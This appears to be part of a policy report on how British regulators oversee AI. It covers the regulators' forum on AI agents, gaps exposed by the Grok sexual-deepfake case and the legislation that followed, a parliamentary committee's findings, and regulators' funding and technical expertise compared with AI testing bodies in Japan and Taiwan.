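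After that, the forum mostly sought views and held events. It asked firms which rules on AI agents they found unclear, but did not intend to offer advice or guidance in reply, according to Financial Institutions News' *DRCF calls for views on Agentic AI and regulatory challenges* (2025). It then held a webinar in December, policy sessions, and roundtables in London and Edinburgh. On 31 March 2026 it published *The Future of Agentic AI* (2026), a paper on possible developments.

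According to the DRCF (2026), firms said in April that they wanted regulators to apply common standards to everything an AI agent does for a customer. They also wanted clearer rules on who is liable when one company's agent operates inside another company's systems, and warned that agents act faster than people can check them. Some suggested that an agent's authority should expire when it finishes its task, for example once it has found the customer a mortgage.

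In June 2026 the forum began a second series, on authentication and trust. HSF Kramer's *FinTech roundup* (2026) reports that the forum asked about digital identity checks and deepfakes, again without planning to answer respondents' questions. This approach reaches more firms than the pilot did and helps regulators learn about problems earlier, but it is less useful to a small company that needs to know whether its own product is legal.

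The four regulators have since taken a joint position on personal AI agents, which act on behalf of individual consumers. On 30 October they published the DRCF's *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026), a statement on how existing law applies to these products and how the regulators will continue to work together. On 16 November they wrote to the chancellor, the culture and business secretaries and the AI minister, who share responsibility for AI and its regulators, to set out what they expected of firms (DRCF, 2026).

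Individual regulators still issue detailed guidance. The FCA published its own later in November (Albu, 2026, *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services*). The guidance mainly covers agents that move money, arrange borrowing or make investments. The FCA warned that some products may need its authorisation at launch, while others may need it later as they develop. A company whose agent also handles personal data and compares phone contracts will need to follow the ICO's and Ofcom's rules as well.

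### Tools for settling overlaps

Regulators and legislators can handle an overlap in several ways, some voluntary and some binding. British regulators already use the voluntary ones for AI, but the binding ones exist only in particular fields.

| Tool | How it works | Position in the UK |
|---|---|---|
| Memorandum of understanding | Two regulators agree in writing how to share information and divide work | In use; the CMA and ICO updated theirs in 2021 |
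| Joint guidance | Regulators explain together how their rules fit | In use, including for personal AI agents |
| Lead regulator | One regulator runs a shared case | The Hub used one to draft each answer; no general rule for AI |
| Duty to consult | The law requires a regulator to ask another before it acts | Exists in some laws on digital services; no general duty for AI |
| Information gateway | The law permits a regulator to pass on confidential information | Exists in separate statutes, with different conditions |
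| Power to resolve conflicts | A body decides when regulators disagree | The Lords committee proposed it in 2021; the government rejected it |

A regulator that uses its legal powers to obtain a company's documents may break the law by giving them to another regulator without an information gateway, which is permission from Parliament to share them. A memorandum can make lawful sharing routine, but it cannot replace that permission. If the FCA found evidence of discrimination in the bank's files, it would need a gateway to pass that evidence to the EHRC.

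The CMA, ICO and Ofcom asked for stronger tools in a 2021 paper for the government, the DRCF's *Embedding coherence and cooperation in the fabric of digital regulators*. According to the law firm Wiggin, their proposals included a review of information gateways, better alignment of regulators' duties, and new duties to consult and cooperate. Parliament has since introduced some duties to consult. The Online Safety Act 2023 requires Ofcom to consult the data protection regulator on its codes of practice, and the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 requires the CMA to consult other regulators on certain decisions that could affect their work. Both duties apply to AI only when it is part of a service or company that the acts cover.

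Appointing a lead regulator can save a firm from repeating itself, but it settles disagreements only if the lead has the power to decide. The Hub's lead regulators could not issue an answer without everyone's approval, and Taiwan's science council is called the lead authority but has little power over the ministries.

British law has let one financial regulator overrule another since 2013, when the Prudential Regulation Authority gained the power to order the Financial Conduct Authority not to take an action that would threaten financial stability. This weakens the government's argument that a power to direct regulators would confuse accountability. However, it is easier to establish who is accountable for a rare veto on one ground than for a general power to settle disputes between four regulators.

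### Whether overlap helps

Overlap can also allow one regulator to act where another fails. The ICO's work with AI developers looks like an example. In October 2026 it announced that ten of them had changed their data protection practices, according to *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents* (Stan, 2026).

The case only partly supports the defence. The FCA and Ofcom have little or no authority over how a developer trains a model, so the ICO was not making up for their neglect. The CMA's merger investigations into AI partnerships concerned harm to competition, which better data practices do not fix. The ICO could act because its remit extends to firms that the other regulators cannot easily reach. That is a reason to have regulators with different remits, even if those remits never overlap.

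The ICO's earlier audit of AI recruitment tools comes closer to a second safeguard, because it dealt with filtering by protected characteristics, which equality law also covers. The ICO could protect candidates from such filtering even if the EHRC never examined the suppliers.

Overlapping oversight protects against one regulator's failure to act only if the others can act alone. The Hub's rule that every regulator must approve an answer was reasonable for joint advice, but the same rule for enforcement would let the most cautious regulator block the others. The DRCF's terms of reference prevent this because the forum's decisions cannot override a member's. This limit makes the forum poor at settling disputes, but it also lets each regulator step in when the others do not.

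## When no regulator covers an AI system

Some harmful uses of AI fall under no regulator, or under one that can deal with only part of the problem. On 4 February 2026, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights asked officials from Ofcom, the ICO and the EHRC whether anything fell between their remits. According to the committee's *Uncorrected oral evidence* (2026), Andrew Breeze of Ofcom answered that nothing immediately came to mind, but added that AI chatbots and image generators had turned out to be at the edge of Ofcom's remit or outside it. The day before, Ofcom had announced that it could not investigate the standalone version of the chatbot Grok for making illegal images.

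### Three kinds of gap

A harmful use of AI can go unaddressed for different reasons, and each needs a different remedy.

| Gap | Example | What could close it |
|---|---|---|
| No regulator oversees the activity | An employer's choice of staff | A new regulator, or a wider remit for an existing one |
| The law does not cover the technology | A chatbot that answers one user at a time | An amendment to the law |
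| The person harmed cannot discover or prove the harm | A biased refusal of a loan | Disclosure, access to evidence and an affordable way to complain |

Britain has no regulator that oversees hiring as the FCA oversees lending. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a think tank that studies AI and data, told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that employment, recruitment and much of the public sector had no regulator (*Uncorrected oral evidence*, 2025). Cross-sector regulators have some powers in these areas. Suppose an employer buys a tool that scores candidates on their tone of voice in a recorded interview. The ICO can ask whether the employer handles the recordings lawfully and fairly, and the EHRC can ask whether the scores put a protected group at a disadvantage. But if the tool works equally badly for every group, neither has an obvious reason to intervene, and no other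 regulator is responsible for checking that it works.

Parts of government have a similar problem. Mary-Ann Stephenson, who chairs the EHRC, told the February hearing that it could work through the health regulators when AI in health care raised questions of equality, but that social security had less regulation. The tax authority, HMRC, had used AI to look for people claiming child benefit after leaving the country. In 63 percent of those cases, Stephenson said, the people had not permanently left. Some had come home across the Irish land border, and others had never taken their flight.

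A law is most likely to miss a new technology when it defines the kinds of product or service it covers. The Equality Act avoids this by prohibiting discrimination however it is carried out. Online safety law has the same weakness that road safety law had with self-driving cars.

When harm is hidden, it may go unaddressed even if the law is adequate. If a bank's biased tool refuses someone a loan, that person sees only their own refusal, while the pattern that would prove discrimination is in the bank's records. A regulator that relies on complaints may never hear about the case, so the effect is much the same as if it lacked the remit or powers to act.

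Even someone who knows that a machine is at fault can struggle to get the problem fixed. The EHRC supported an Uber Eats driver who could not log on to work because facial recognition software did not recognise him. The software was worse at recognising black faces. Stephenson said the driver had found it very hard to find any way to resolve the problem other than going to court, which he could not have afforded without the EHRC's help.

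### The Ada Lovelace Institute's legal analyses

The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Regulating AI in the UK* (2023), published after the government's white paper, is the best-known attempt to test the whole of British law for such gaps. It assessed the government's plans for coverage, capability and urgency, using desk research, two expert roundtables, a nationally representative survey and an independent legal analysis by the law firm AWO.

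Alex Lawrence-Archer, a solicitor at AWO, said the firm thought effective protection required regulation, strong regulators, rights to redress, and realistic ways for people to enforce those rights (Computer Weekly, *‘Significant gaps’ in UK AI regulation, says Ada Lovelace Institute*). This is a more demanding test than asking whether some statute applies. The Uber Eats driver had a legal right and a regulator willing to help, but someone in his position without that help would have had no realistic way to enforce the right.

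AWO found "significant gaps" that could leave harm from AI without adequate prevention or remedy. The Ada Lovelace Institute concluded that safeguards for decisions made with AI did not properly protect people, and it asked the government to rethink parts of a data protection bill then before Parliament. The bill would have removed a ban on many kinds of fully automated decision and required safeguards instead, such as a way for people to contest the result. The institute thought this would protect people less in practice.

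That bill lapsed at the 2024 election, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 relaxed the rules in a similar way. William Malcolm of the ICO told the Joint Committee that safeguards remained central to the new law and that the ICO would write a code of practice on automated decisions. The Act also lets the ICO compel witnesses and make a company pay for an independent technical report on its system. By AWO's test, the rules have become looser since 2023, while one of the main regulators has become stronger. The technical reports could help especially with hidden harm, since they let the ICO examine how a system works without relying on the company's account.

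What companies must do before putting a system into use has changed less. In *New rules?*, a later report for the institute, Smakman and Davies (2024) compared AI with medicines, finance and climate policy. They found that developers and deployers in most sectors still faced few requirements to make sure an AI system was safe or effective before it was used. They accepted that data protection and equality law gave people important protections, and wanted to build on those laws. For people with nowhere to complain, they suggested an ombudsman-style service that would help resolve complaints, direct people to the right regulator, and inform the government about the kinds of harm people were experiencing.

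In December 2025 the institute published a second analysis by AWO, on what it called advanced AI assistants, which include AI agents and the latest chatbots. AWO examined how data protection, consumer, contract and human rights law would apply in four hypothetical scenarios. In one, an assistant gradually reflects and reinforces a user's political leanings until the user's views become more intolerant. Tech Policy Press' *UK Laws Do Not Provide Effective Protection from Chatbot Harms* reports that AWO found significant legal gaps in all four scenarios. The laws that did apply were often an awkward fit. The institute concluded that the law of England and Wales gave "no meaningful protection" against harm from these assistants, according to MLex's *UK law inadequate for protection against advanced AI assistants, study finds* (2025).

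"No meaningful protection" is a strong claim to rest on four scenarios the researchers chose themselves. The method can show how a court or regulator would probably treat a case, but not how often such cases happen. Many legislators would also hesitate to regulate the harm in the political scenario, because a law against making people's opinions less tolerant would raise free speech problems. Early in 2026, however, a real case exposed a gap that nobody wanted to defend.

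### Grok's sexualised images

Grok is a chatbot made by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. People could use it through its account on the social network X, where other users could see its replies, or through a separate service. Around the start of 2026, reports spread that people were using the X account to make and share sexual deepfakes of real people, including children.

Ofcom contacted X on 5 January and opened a formal investigation on 12 January. The week after, it sent X information requests that the company was legally bound to answer. It was also considering whether to investigate xAI. On 3 February Ofcom (2026) published an unusually frank explanation of what it could and could not do:

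| What Grok did | What Ofcom could investigate |
|---|---|
| Made an illegal image that people shared on X | Whether X had assessed the risk, limited the image's spread and taken it down quickly |
| Made an illegal image for one user of the standalone service | Nothing about the making of the image |
| Produced pornography on the standalone service | Whether xAI used effective age checks to keep children out |

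The Online Safety Act 2023 broadly covers services on which users share content with one another, search services, and services that publish pornography. A chatbot is outside the Act if people can interact only with the chatbot, it does not search multiple websites or databases for its answers, and it cannot generate pornography. Even when a chatbot is within the Act, the duties on illegal content apply only to material that users share or that comes up in a search, so they do not cover an image that the model generates from its own training for one person.

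Whether Ofcom could act therefore depended on features that had little to do with the harm. Two services could use the same model to make the same picture of a woman, but Ofcom's duties and powers would differ if only one let users share it. Parliament had some reason to write the Act this way, since it was mainly concerned with how social networks spread material their users posted. It made much less provision for services that produced illegal material themselves.

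The ICO opened its own, wider investigation into both X and xAI on 3 February, covering Grok's development as well as its use. It set out to establish whether the companies had processed personal data lawfully, fairly and transparently, and whether they had built in safeguards against harmful manipulated images. The ICO could investigate because a picture of an identifiable person is personal data whichever version of Grok produces it. But data protection law would be much less useful against sexual images of invented people.

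Criminal law covered some of the users' conduct. Possessing a sexual image of a child, even an artificial one, was already an offence, and so was sharing an intimate image of anyone without their consent. Creating an intimate image of an adult without their consent became an offence only on 6 February. Ministers had decided during the scandal to bring that law into force urgently, as SCL's *Ofcom launches investigation into X over Grok sexualised imagery* reported. Prosecutors could then pursue the people who asked for the images, but prosecuting individuals is a slow way to deal with a service that can produce such images in large numbers.

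Ofcom's investigation of X shows that jurisdiction does not guarantee a quick result. X said early on that it had introduced measures to address the problem. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company and its compliance with duties* (2026), last updated on 14 October, listed the case as still open after nine months, with no provisional finding. Ofcom had discovered that some accounts could get past X's age gates for pornography, a fault not directly related to the reports about Grok, and X fixed it at once. Ofcom then set aside the child protection part of the case for the time being to concentrate on illegal content.

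If Ofcom finds a breach, it can fine X up to £18 million or 10 percent of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. It can also ask a court to order other companies to block a service or stop supplying it, but Ofcom officials regard that procedure as slow. In *Online Safety Act*, a letter to a House of Lords committee, Griffiths (2026) explained that an interim order needs much the same evidence as a full one. He suggested that Parliament consider letting Ofcom order urgent interim action itself when there is a risk of serious harm.

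### How the government responded

Ministers knew before the scandal that the Act did not cover every chatbot. On 3 December 2025 Liz Kendall, then the technology secretary, had discussed with a Commons committee how to regulate them. In January she acknowledged the gap again and promised to legislate if necessary.

In March the government proposed an amendment to the Crime and Policing Bill, which was already in Parliament, that would let ministers change the Online Safety Act to deal with AI. Hanson and Levitt (2026) explained in *Letter from Lord Hanson and Baroness Levitt to Lord Davies* that the government did this because the Act applied unevenly to generative AI and did not cover services that drew only on their underlying model and had no means of sharing content.

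On 18 March, the House of Lords voted to make it a crime to develop or supply a chatbot that produced certain kinds of content. RPC's *Legislative proposal to criminalise unsafe AI chatbots* reports that the government preferred to extend the existing regulatory system to AI services. Ofcom would then check companies' safeguards, whereas under the Lords' proposal prosecutors would have had to prove an offence after the event.

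The bill became law on 29 April 2026. According to MLex's *Online platforms, AI providers face tighter UK duties* (2026), it requires companies to remove an intimate image within 48 hours of being told that the person in it did not consent, and to stop anyone uploading it again. It also criminalises tools that "nudify" photographs. For chatbots, the law only gives ministers a power to act later. Osborne Clarke's *Online Safety* explains that they can amend the Online Safety Act to address illegal AI-generated content and the use of "AI services", a term broad enough to include a chatbot that talks to only one person.

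Ministers therefore still had to write regulations before chatbot companies had new duties. In October, *The Online Safety Act* (Woodhouse, 2026), a briefing for members of Parliament, still described the Act as covering user-to-user and search services, and reported calls to strengthen it against harm from AI. Ofcom had meanwhile been pressing the companies it could already regulate, and in September it warned them that they had only weeks left to introduce measures to stop illegal intimate images and deepfakes spreading on their platforms (Ofcom, 2026).

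Japan launched its own investigation in January 2026 and asked X for changes, The Vibes reported. Japanese officials had no power under the AI Promotion Act to make the company hand over information, whereas Ofcom did. The two countries differed less over the standalone service, because Ofcom could not investigate the making of the images there either. Only the ICO's investigation clearly gave Britain an advantage there.

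Taiwan's AI Basic Act took effect on 14 January, two days after Ofcom opened its investigation. The Act would have been little immediate help with Grok, because it puts no duties on companies and because the communications regulator, which might have taken up the matter, was already short of commissioners.

### The Joint Committee's findings

Grok was one of many cases before the Joint Committee on Human Rights, which began its inquiry in July 2025, received more than 70 written submissions and held ten hearings. On 14 September 2026 the committee published its report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), which concluded that British law was not protecting people adequately. Rijo (2026), in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers*, counts 39 conclusions and 20 recommendations in the report.

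The chapter on existing protections follows an AI system from its design to its use and then to what happens when something goes wrong. The committee's first complaint is that the law intervenes late. Most of the laws that could apply to AI do so when somebody deploys it, which puts the responsibility on users of a system and not on its designers. (Gaps at the level of the developer also take up most of the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's November report.)

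The committee also found that regulators could not test AI systems before their release or keep dangerous ones off the market. At the February hearing, Baroness Chakrabarti, a committee member, asked the three regulators whether any of them could approve or refuse a new AI product. Stephenson said that the EHRC could not. Malcolm said that organisations had to consult the ICO about some high-risk uses of personal data, but that the ICO had "no veto as such". The committee's finding is fair for these regulators and most others, but too sweeping for British regulation as a whole, since medical devices that use AI can need checks before sale.

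Once a system is in use, the committee's main concern is secrecy. People often do not know that an organisation has used AI to make a decision about them. If they find out, they may be unable to learn why the system produced its result, or whether the fault came from the model, the data or the organisation using it. The committee doubts that human supervision solves this. An official who approves every recommendation adds little protection, and the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026) states that the mere presence of a "human in the loop" does not amount to meaningful human involvement.

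The committee found that when harm occurred, liability was often uncertain, and that one fault could quickly affect a great many people. Regulators do not necessarily give individuals a remedy. Ofcom, for example, uses complaints about online services as evidence of how well companies protect their users, but Woodhouse notes that it cannot resolve individual cases.

The committee heard examples that the law covers to varying degrees. Some employers had used AI to flag workers for disciplinary action without reasonable cause. Other systems profiled prisoners in ways that disproportionately affected Black and minority ethnic people, or scanned faces in public places without consent. Equality and data protection law apply to much of this conduct, but prisoners and warehouse workers have difficulty finding out what the system did and then doing something about it.

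The committee called the legal landscape "patchy and confused", and wrote that many regulators dealt with some of the harms but that "no single body co-ordinates regulation of AI". That last claim does not quite describe how the system was meant to work, because the government gave itself the coordinating task in 2023 and the DRCF coordinates four of the main regulators. It is easier to defend as a description of autumn 2026, when DSIT had gone and it was unclear who had taken over its coordinating work.

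The committee added that this lack of coordination "leaves gaps". That is only partly convincing. Better coordination might have alerted ministers to the problem with chatbots sooner, but Ofcom and the ICO were already working closely together on Grok, and only Parliament could have brought the standalone service's images within the Online Safety Act. The committee's own proposals reflect this, because they depend mostly on new legislation, including legislation to create a single AI regulator.

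Several of the other proposals closely match the gaps. To deal with hidden harm, the committee would make organisations disclose when they used AI in decisions with significant effects and explain what they used it for. High-risk systems would need approval before anyone could supply or deploy them. The committee would also ban some practices, such as inferring people's emotions. At the February hearing, Alex Sobel, a Labour member of the committee, had asked Malcolm about AI agents and about whether anybody in Britain regulated emotion inference, and Malcolm answered only the question about agents.

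The government had two months to reply, until 14 November. Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights* reports that the deadline passed with no commitments. The group, which campaigns on surveillance and data, and other organisations have since written to the prime minister and the AI minister to object.

### The case for amending particular laws

One can reasonably argue that the committee exaggerated the problem. Nearly every consequential use of AI on people involves personal data, so data protection law applies to it, and equality law applies to employers and service providers throughout the economy. The regulators that enforce these laws did not ask for a new legal system. At the February hearing, Malcolm said the ICO had the powers it needed. On bias, Stephenson said the problem was "less about powers" than about the EHRC's capacity to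 use them. On this view, the government should fund regulators properly, and Parliament should amend particular laws when a case falls outside them.

Regulators have an interest in saying their powers are sufficient, especially to a committee considering whether to put a new body over them. Still, their evidence fits the known cases better than the claim that AI operates in a legal vacuum. Some apparent gaps are also deliberate. Breeze knew of no British organisation that regulates legal misinformation, and explained that Parliament had chosen to leave harmful but legal content out of the Online Safety Act, except where it harms children. People may disagree with that choice, but a government that respects it would not treat the gap as a mistake to correct.

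The response to Grok is the best evidence both for and against this approach. Parliament gave ministers the power they needed less than four months after Ofcom opened its investigation, without having to define or regulate AI in general. But the timing was lucky, because a suitable bill was already going through. Ministers had known about the gap beforehand and had not closed it, and in October they had still not brought the remaining chatbots under the Act. The response to live facial recognition was far slower. Stephenson said the technology was first used in 2016 and the government was only now looking into regulating it.

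Fixing one law at a time works best when the harm is easy to see. Grok's images appeared on a public social network, where journalists and victims could find them and show them to ministers. A hiring tool that arbitrarily rejects good candidates produces no such evidence, and each candidate may assume that someone else was better. Someone has to be able to detect this kind of harm before Parliament can amend a law to deal with it.

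## Whether regulators have the expertise

To find out whether a hiring tool rejects good candidates arbitrarily, a regulator needs technical staff who can design a test, the tools and access to run it, and knowledge of how employers use such software. Access means having suitable test data and either a copy of the system or permission to query it.

Technical skill and knowledge of a sector are different kinds of expertise, and overseeing facial recognition takes both. In her February 2026 evidence to the Joint Committee on Human Rights, Mary-Ann Stephenson of the EHRC cited a Home Office report on the algorithm used with the police national database. Its rate of false matches reached 9.9 percent for black women. Finding such a disparity requires running the algorithm on faces whose identity is known and counting the errors for each group. Stephenson also said that police in London had used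 live facial recognition much more in areas with larger minority-ethnic populations. Finding that pattern requires knowledge of where and how the police use the software, which testing the software can't provide.

Hub-and-spoke oversight multiplies the need for technical staff and testing tools. If fourteen regulators oversee firms that use the same general-purpose model, and each wants to test it, all fourteen must recruit people with the same scarce skills and negotiate access with the same developer, whereas a single AI regulator could do this work once.

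Leaving AI oversight to sector regulators makes use of their knowledge of the sector. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), for example, has been examining AI that interprets X-ray images of welds and AI that separates intermediate-level nuclear waste from low-level waste. Its inspectors already know what a missed weld flaw can lead to. A new AI regulator would have to learn this, along with the equivalent for banking, medicine and every other industry.

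### What regulators said they lacked in 2022

The Alan Turing Institute's *Common Regulatory Capacity for AI* (2022), commissioned by the government's Office for AI, is the most detailed study of the problem in Britain. The researchers interviewed staff at regulators of different sizes and in different sectors, and piloted a survey meant to measure how ready each regulator was for AI. According to a summary by the Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin, the researchers' list of regulators ranged from the Bank of England to the Farriers Registration Council, which oversees people who shoe horses.

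Regulators of every size reported significant gaps in knowledge, skills, money and coordination with one another, and had difficulty attracting and keeping specialists. The weakness they mentioned most was a lack of what the researchers called "absorptive capacity", the ability to take in new knowledge about AI, spread it through the organisation and change how people work. A regulator without this ability could hire good engineers and still make little use of what they found. Staff largely blamed the lack of absorptive capacity on weak senior leadership.

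Regulators also had no shared vocabulary. One interviewee complained that "people are talking about the same thing but in different ways". This makes it harder for one regulator to use another's work, even when both are willing.

Interviews record what staff believe about their own organisations, and few public bodies tell researchers that they have enough money. The study also predates ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, so it cannot show how well regulators understand current models. Its account of how regulators might share expertise has aged better:

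| Option | What the regulators thought of it |
|---|---|
| A single AI regulator for the whole economy | Unanimously opposed |
| A coordinating or resource unit inside government | Opposed, because it could threaten their independence |
| Existing groups of regulators | Useful, but they covered only some regulators and some needs, and lacked secure funding |
| A shared hub at an independent research institution | Favoured, partly because regulators could discuss problems there openly |

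The researchers recommended the last option, an AI and Regulation Common Capacity Hub that would train regulators' staff, build shared tools, look for gaps in regulation, and help regulators lend one another people and equipment. Membership would be voluntary, and the hub would have to be useful to small regulators as well as large ones. Gilbert + Tobin report that the study's example was PEReN, a French centre that provides data scientists to the regulators of digital platforms. But PEReN belongs to the French government, so it is closer to the option the British regulators opposed.

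Some of these preferences are unsurprising. Existing regulators would lose authority to a single AI regulator. The researchers wanted a respected and politically independent centre of AI expertise to run the hub, and their own institute fitted that description well. In 2023, the government instead gave the central functions, including support for regulators, to its own officials at DSIT.

### The £10 million

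When the government announced its £10 million for regulators in February 2024, ministers were still designing a way to allocate it, according to a written answer to Parliament reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Question to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology*. They expected to open the fund that summer and distribute the money over two financial years, up to the spring of 2026.

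In *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)*, published in May 2024, the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee called the sum "clearly insufficient" and described the regulators' difficulty as one of capacity. It calculated that if the fourteen bodies that ministers had asked for AI plans shared the money equally, each would get the equivalent of about 0.0085 percent of Microsoft's annual UK turnover.

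The number of staff the money would pay for is more informative than this comparison, because a regulator does not need to match the income of the companies it oversees. The same committee report gives figures for the Incubator for Artificial Intelligence, a government team that builds AI tools for public services. The National Audit Office estimated that the Incubator would need £101 million over five years, and the government planned for it to have seventy staff.

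| Calculation | Amount |
|---|---|
| £10 million shared equally among fourteen regulators | About £714,000 each |
| The same, per year over two years | About £357,000 each |
| The Incubator's cost per member of staff per year, including equipment and other costs | About £289,000 |

On these figures, each regulator could have paid for one fully equipped specialist, with a little left over. Counting only salary and pension, at £100,000 a year per specialist, each regulator could have hired three for two years, but would then have needed other funding to keep them. In 2023 the government gave £100 million to the taskforce that became AISI, ten times what it offered the regulators.

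The July 2024 election brought in a new government before the fund was due to be running. In its reply to the committee, the new government promised to support regulators partly through a new Regulatory Innovation Office, according to SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report* (2025). That office then set up an AI Capability Fund, which had awarded £3.6 million by October 2025, according to the office's report on its first year (Regulatory Innovation Office, 2025). It is unclear whether this was separate money or part of the £10 million promised in 2024 under a new name, but it was little more than a third of that amount.

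Several of the awards are public:

| Recipient | Purpose |
|---|---|
| DRCF (£800,000) | A prototype online library of digital regulation for businesses |
| ONR (£261,028) | A sandbox on AI in nuclear installations, from September 2025 to March 2026 |
| Ofgem, the energy regulator | An AI tool to speed up approvals for clean energy infrastructure |
| Civil Aviation Authority | AI to analyse reports of air accidents and speed up the use of drones |

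The Turing researchers distinguished between regulating AI and using AI to regulate, and the awards to Ofgem and the Civil Aviation Authority are mostly for the latter. The DRCF's library helps firms find rules, but does not make its members better able to test AI systems. The nuclear project comes closest to what MPs asked for, because ONR and the Environment Agency were to examine real uses of AI with the industry. ONR (2025) also planned to involve regulators from outside the nuclear sector.

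The Turing researchers argued that regulators learn about AI by using it, so they would have seen some value in the other awards too. But using an AI tool to process applications faster does not teach an official how to find a hidden bias in someone else's tool. The office that runs the fund exists to make Britain the best place to invest in new technologies, and the fund's choices also follow from that purpose. The UK government's *Investment in British AI companies hits record levels* announced £2.7 million of the awards in September 2025, and in it ministers said the money would help regulators to "streamline the regulatory environment".

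MPs had suggested another source of funding, a one-off or recurring levy on industry. Many regulators already charge industry. Financial firms' fees cover all the FCA's costs, and the ICO receives fees and a government grant. Ofcom also charges the companies it regulates, but the Treasury caps its total spending. Ofcom's chief executive, Melanie Dawes, told the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that the cap had not risen in cash terms for many years and that Ofcom would need new resources if ministers wanted it to do more on AI. A levy would therefore help Ofcom only if the Treasury let it spend the proceeds.

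### Where the specialists work

Nobody has a reliable count of the people who work on AI at British regulators. After the 2023 white paper, an MP asked how many staff and how much money the regulators sponsored by DSIT devoted to AI. According to Parallel Parliament, ministers answered that they could not easily separate AI from the regulators' other work. This is fair for a regulator such as the ICO, where the same lawyer may handle cases about both AI companies and lost laptops. But the government was therefore relying on regulators to oversee AI without knowing how many people they had to do it.

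The figures that regulators and ministers have given since then measure different things:

| Body | Specialists | Date |
|---|---|---|
| AISI | More than 100 technical specialists | October 2026 |
| Ofcom | About 100 technology experts and about 60 experts in AI and machine learning | February 2026 |
| CMA | 80 people in its data, technology and analytics unit | Early 2026 |

Ofcom did not make clear whether its sixty AI experts are among the hundred technology experts, and many of the CMA's eighty probably work on data analysis that has little to do with overseeing AI. Still, the table shows that there is expertise outside the centre. Ofcom alone has more than half as many AI experts as AISI has technical specialists. It also has a lot of work for them. It estimates that the Online Safety Act covers about 150,000 online services, and it regulates broadcasting, telecoms and post as well.

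According to Bird & Bird, regulators beyond the best-known few have less money and technical expertise to deal with AI meaningfully. The EHRC is the clearest case. Its budget was set in 2012 at £17.1 million, then the minimum it needed to perform its statutory functions, and was still that amount in early 2026. Stephenson described this as a cut of 35 percent over ten years and expected only a small cost-of-living increase the following year. The EHRC said that it would need more money to apply the white paper's five principles and that the government had provided none, Local Government Lawyer reported.

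In early 2025 the government promised to discuss regulators' future AI capacity with them before it set departmental budgets. Stephenson told the Joint Committee that this "did not happen for us". The bank's loan-screening tool illustrates the consequences. The EHRC has strong powers to gather evidence and can examine the data behind a system that appears to discriminate. It would be the natural regulator to establish whether the bank's refusals were unlawful, but it is among those least able to pay for the analysis.

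A regulator can also buy expertise. Through its AI Live Testing service, the FCA works with a private company, Advai, to help financial firms assess AI systems that are ready for use, and it learns how its sector uses AI in the process. This arrangement suits a regulator that can raise fees from a wealthy industry. For regulators with little money, the ICO's new power to make a company pay for an independent technical report is more promising, though the ICO still needs staff who can specify the report and judge its quality.

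### The testing bodies in the UK, Japan and Taiwan

If developers give AISI access to their models before release, it looks for dangerous capabilities and checks whether the safeguards work. In October its scientists were evaluating the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, according to Narayan.

The best evidence that a sector regulator can draw on AISI's work is Narayan's testimony to the Joint Committee on Human Rights in February 2026. In the transcript, *Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence* (2026), he said that AISI "co-ordinates and often speaks to" representatives of Ofcom to help it act on risks both before and after companies deploy a system. He did not describe a specific test that AISI had carried out for Ofcom, or one that had led to enforcement.

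Regular conversations with AISI are useful, but they don't give every regulator a service it can call on. AISI has no basis in statute, so no regulator has a legal right to its help. The regulator in Narayan's example also has dozens of its own AI experts, who know what to ask AISI and can understand the answer. The EHRC or the care home regulator would probably gain more from the same help, but would find it harder to ask for.

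Japan's AI Safety Institute has a wider range of tasks. The second Basic Plan, published by the Cabinet Office, makes it responsible for technical evaluations of AI models, including tests of their ability to carry out cyberattacks. It is also meant to help write safety guidelines, collect and share reports of incidents and weaknesses in AI systems, and work on international standards. The government plans to recruit more technical experts for the institute and improve its testing facilities.

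Ministries are supposed to take account of the institute's test results, but the plan's only commitment on this is to "establish mechanisms", which suggests that they had no reliable way to do so in July 2026. If the government creates one, Japanese regulators will have clearer access to central expertise than British ones. The Cabinet Office leads the measure, with the communications and economy ministries among its partners, and the ministers in charge of most regulators sit on the Headquarters. A ministry could still decide that a test result didn't require it to change its rules.

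Taiwan's AI Evaluation Center opened in December 2023 under MODA, the ministry that already advises sector regulators on classifying and testing AI. The centre tests AI products, particularly language models. In the hospital example, its experience with language models would be of limited use for a program that reads chest scans. The health ministry would need people who understand both medical images and how doctors rely on them.

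### Sharing specialists or hiring them

The case for pooling expertise is strongest when many regulators need the answer to the same technical question. For example, if a general-purpose model gives different scores to otherwise identical applicants with different names, it does so whether a bank, a landlord or an employer is asking. One team can design the test, run it, and share the results with every regulator concerned. Developers are also more likely to give early access to one trusted team than to a hundred regulators, and fewer copies of confidential material mean fewer chances of a leak.

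Pooling also makes better use of a small budget. At the Incubator's cost per person, £10 million would have paid for either one specialist at each of fourteen regulators or a single team of about seventeen for two years. A lone specialist has no colleagues to check their work, cannot know every kind of AI, and leaves the regulator without a specialist when they move to a better-paid job. Regulators that recruit separately also bid against one another for the same few people. A shared team is the only realistic way for a body as small as the Farriers Registration Council to get specialist help.

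However, a regulator that relies on a central team also depends on that team's priorities. Narayan told the committee that AISI had changed its name from the AI Safety Institute because AI increasingly affected national security and the institute was concentrating on those questions. An institute with that mission might reasonably put a test for cyberattacks ahead of a complaint about a recruitment tool. The complaint could then wait for months, even if the responsible regulator considered it urgent.

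Regulators also need their own experts to use the results of AI tests. To decide whether a bank has treated customers fairly, the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) needs more than a report on the model. It has to know how the bank set the threshold for a loan, whether staff could overrule the software, and what happened to rejected applicants. If the bank appeals, the FCA will struggle to defend its reasoning unless someone on its staff understands the test. A central team may also be unable to see the bank's files, because the FCA would need legal permission to share them.

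Experts at the centre cannot easily make up for a lack of knowledge about particular sectors. In February 2026, Chi Onwurah, chair of the House of Commons science committee, asked Narayan whether anyone had finished the promised review of gaps in regulators' powers. Narayan said he had not seen a single assessment of gaps across AI. He could speak about online safety, which his department covered, but not about regulators that answered to other departments.

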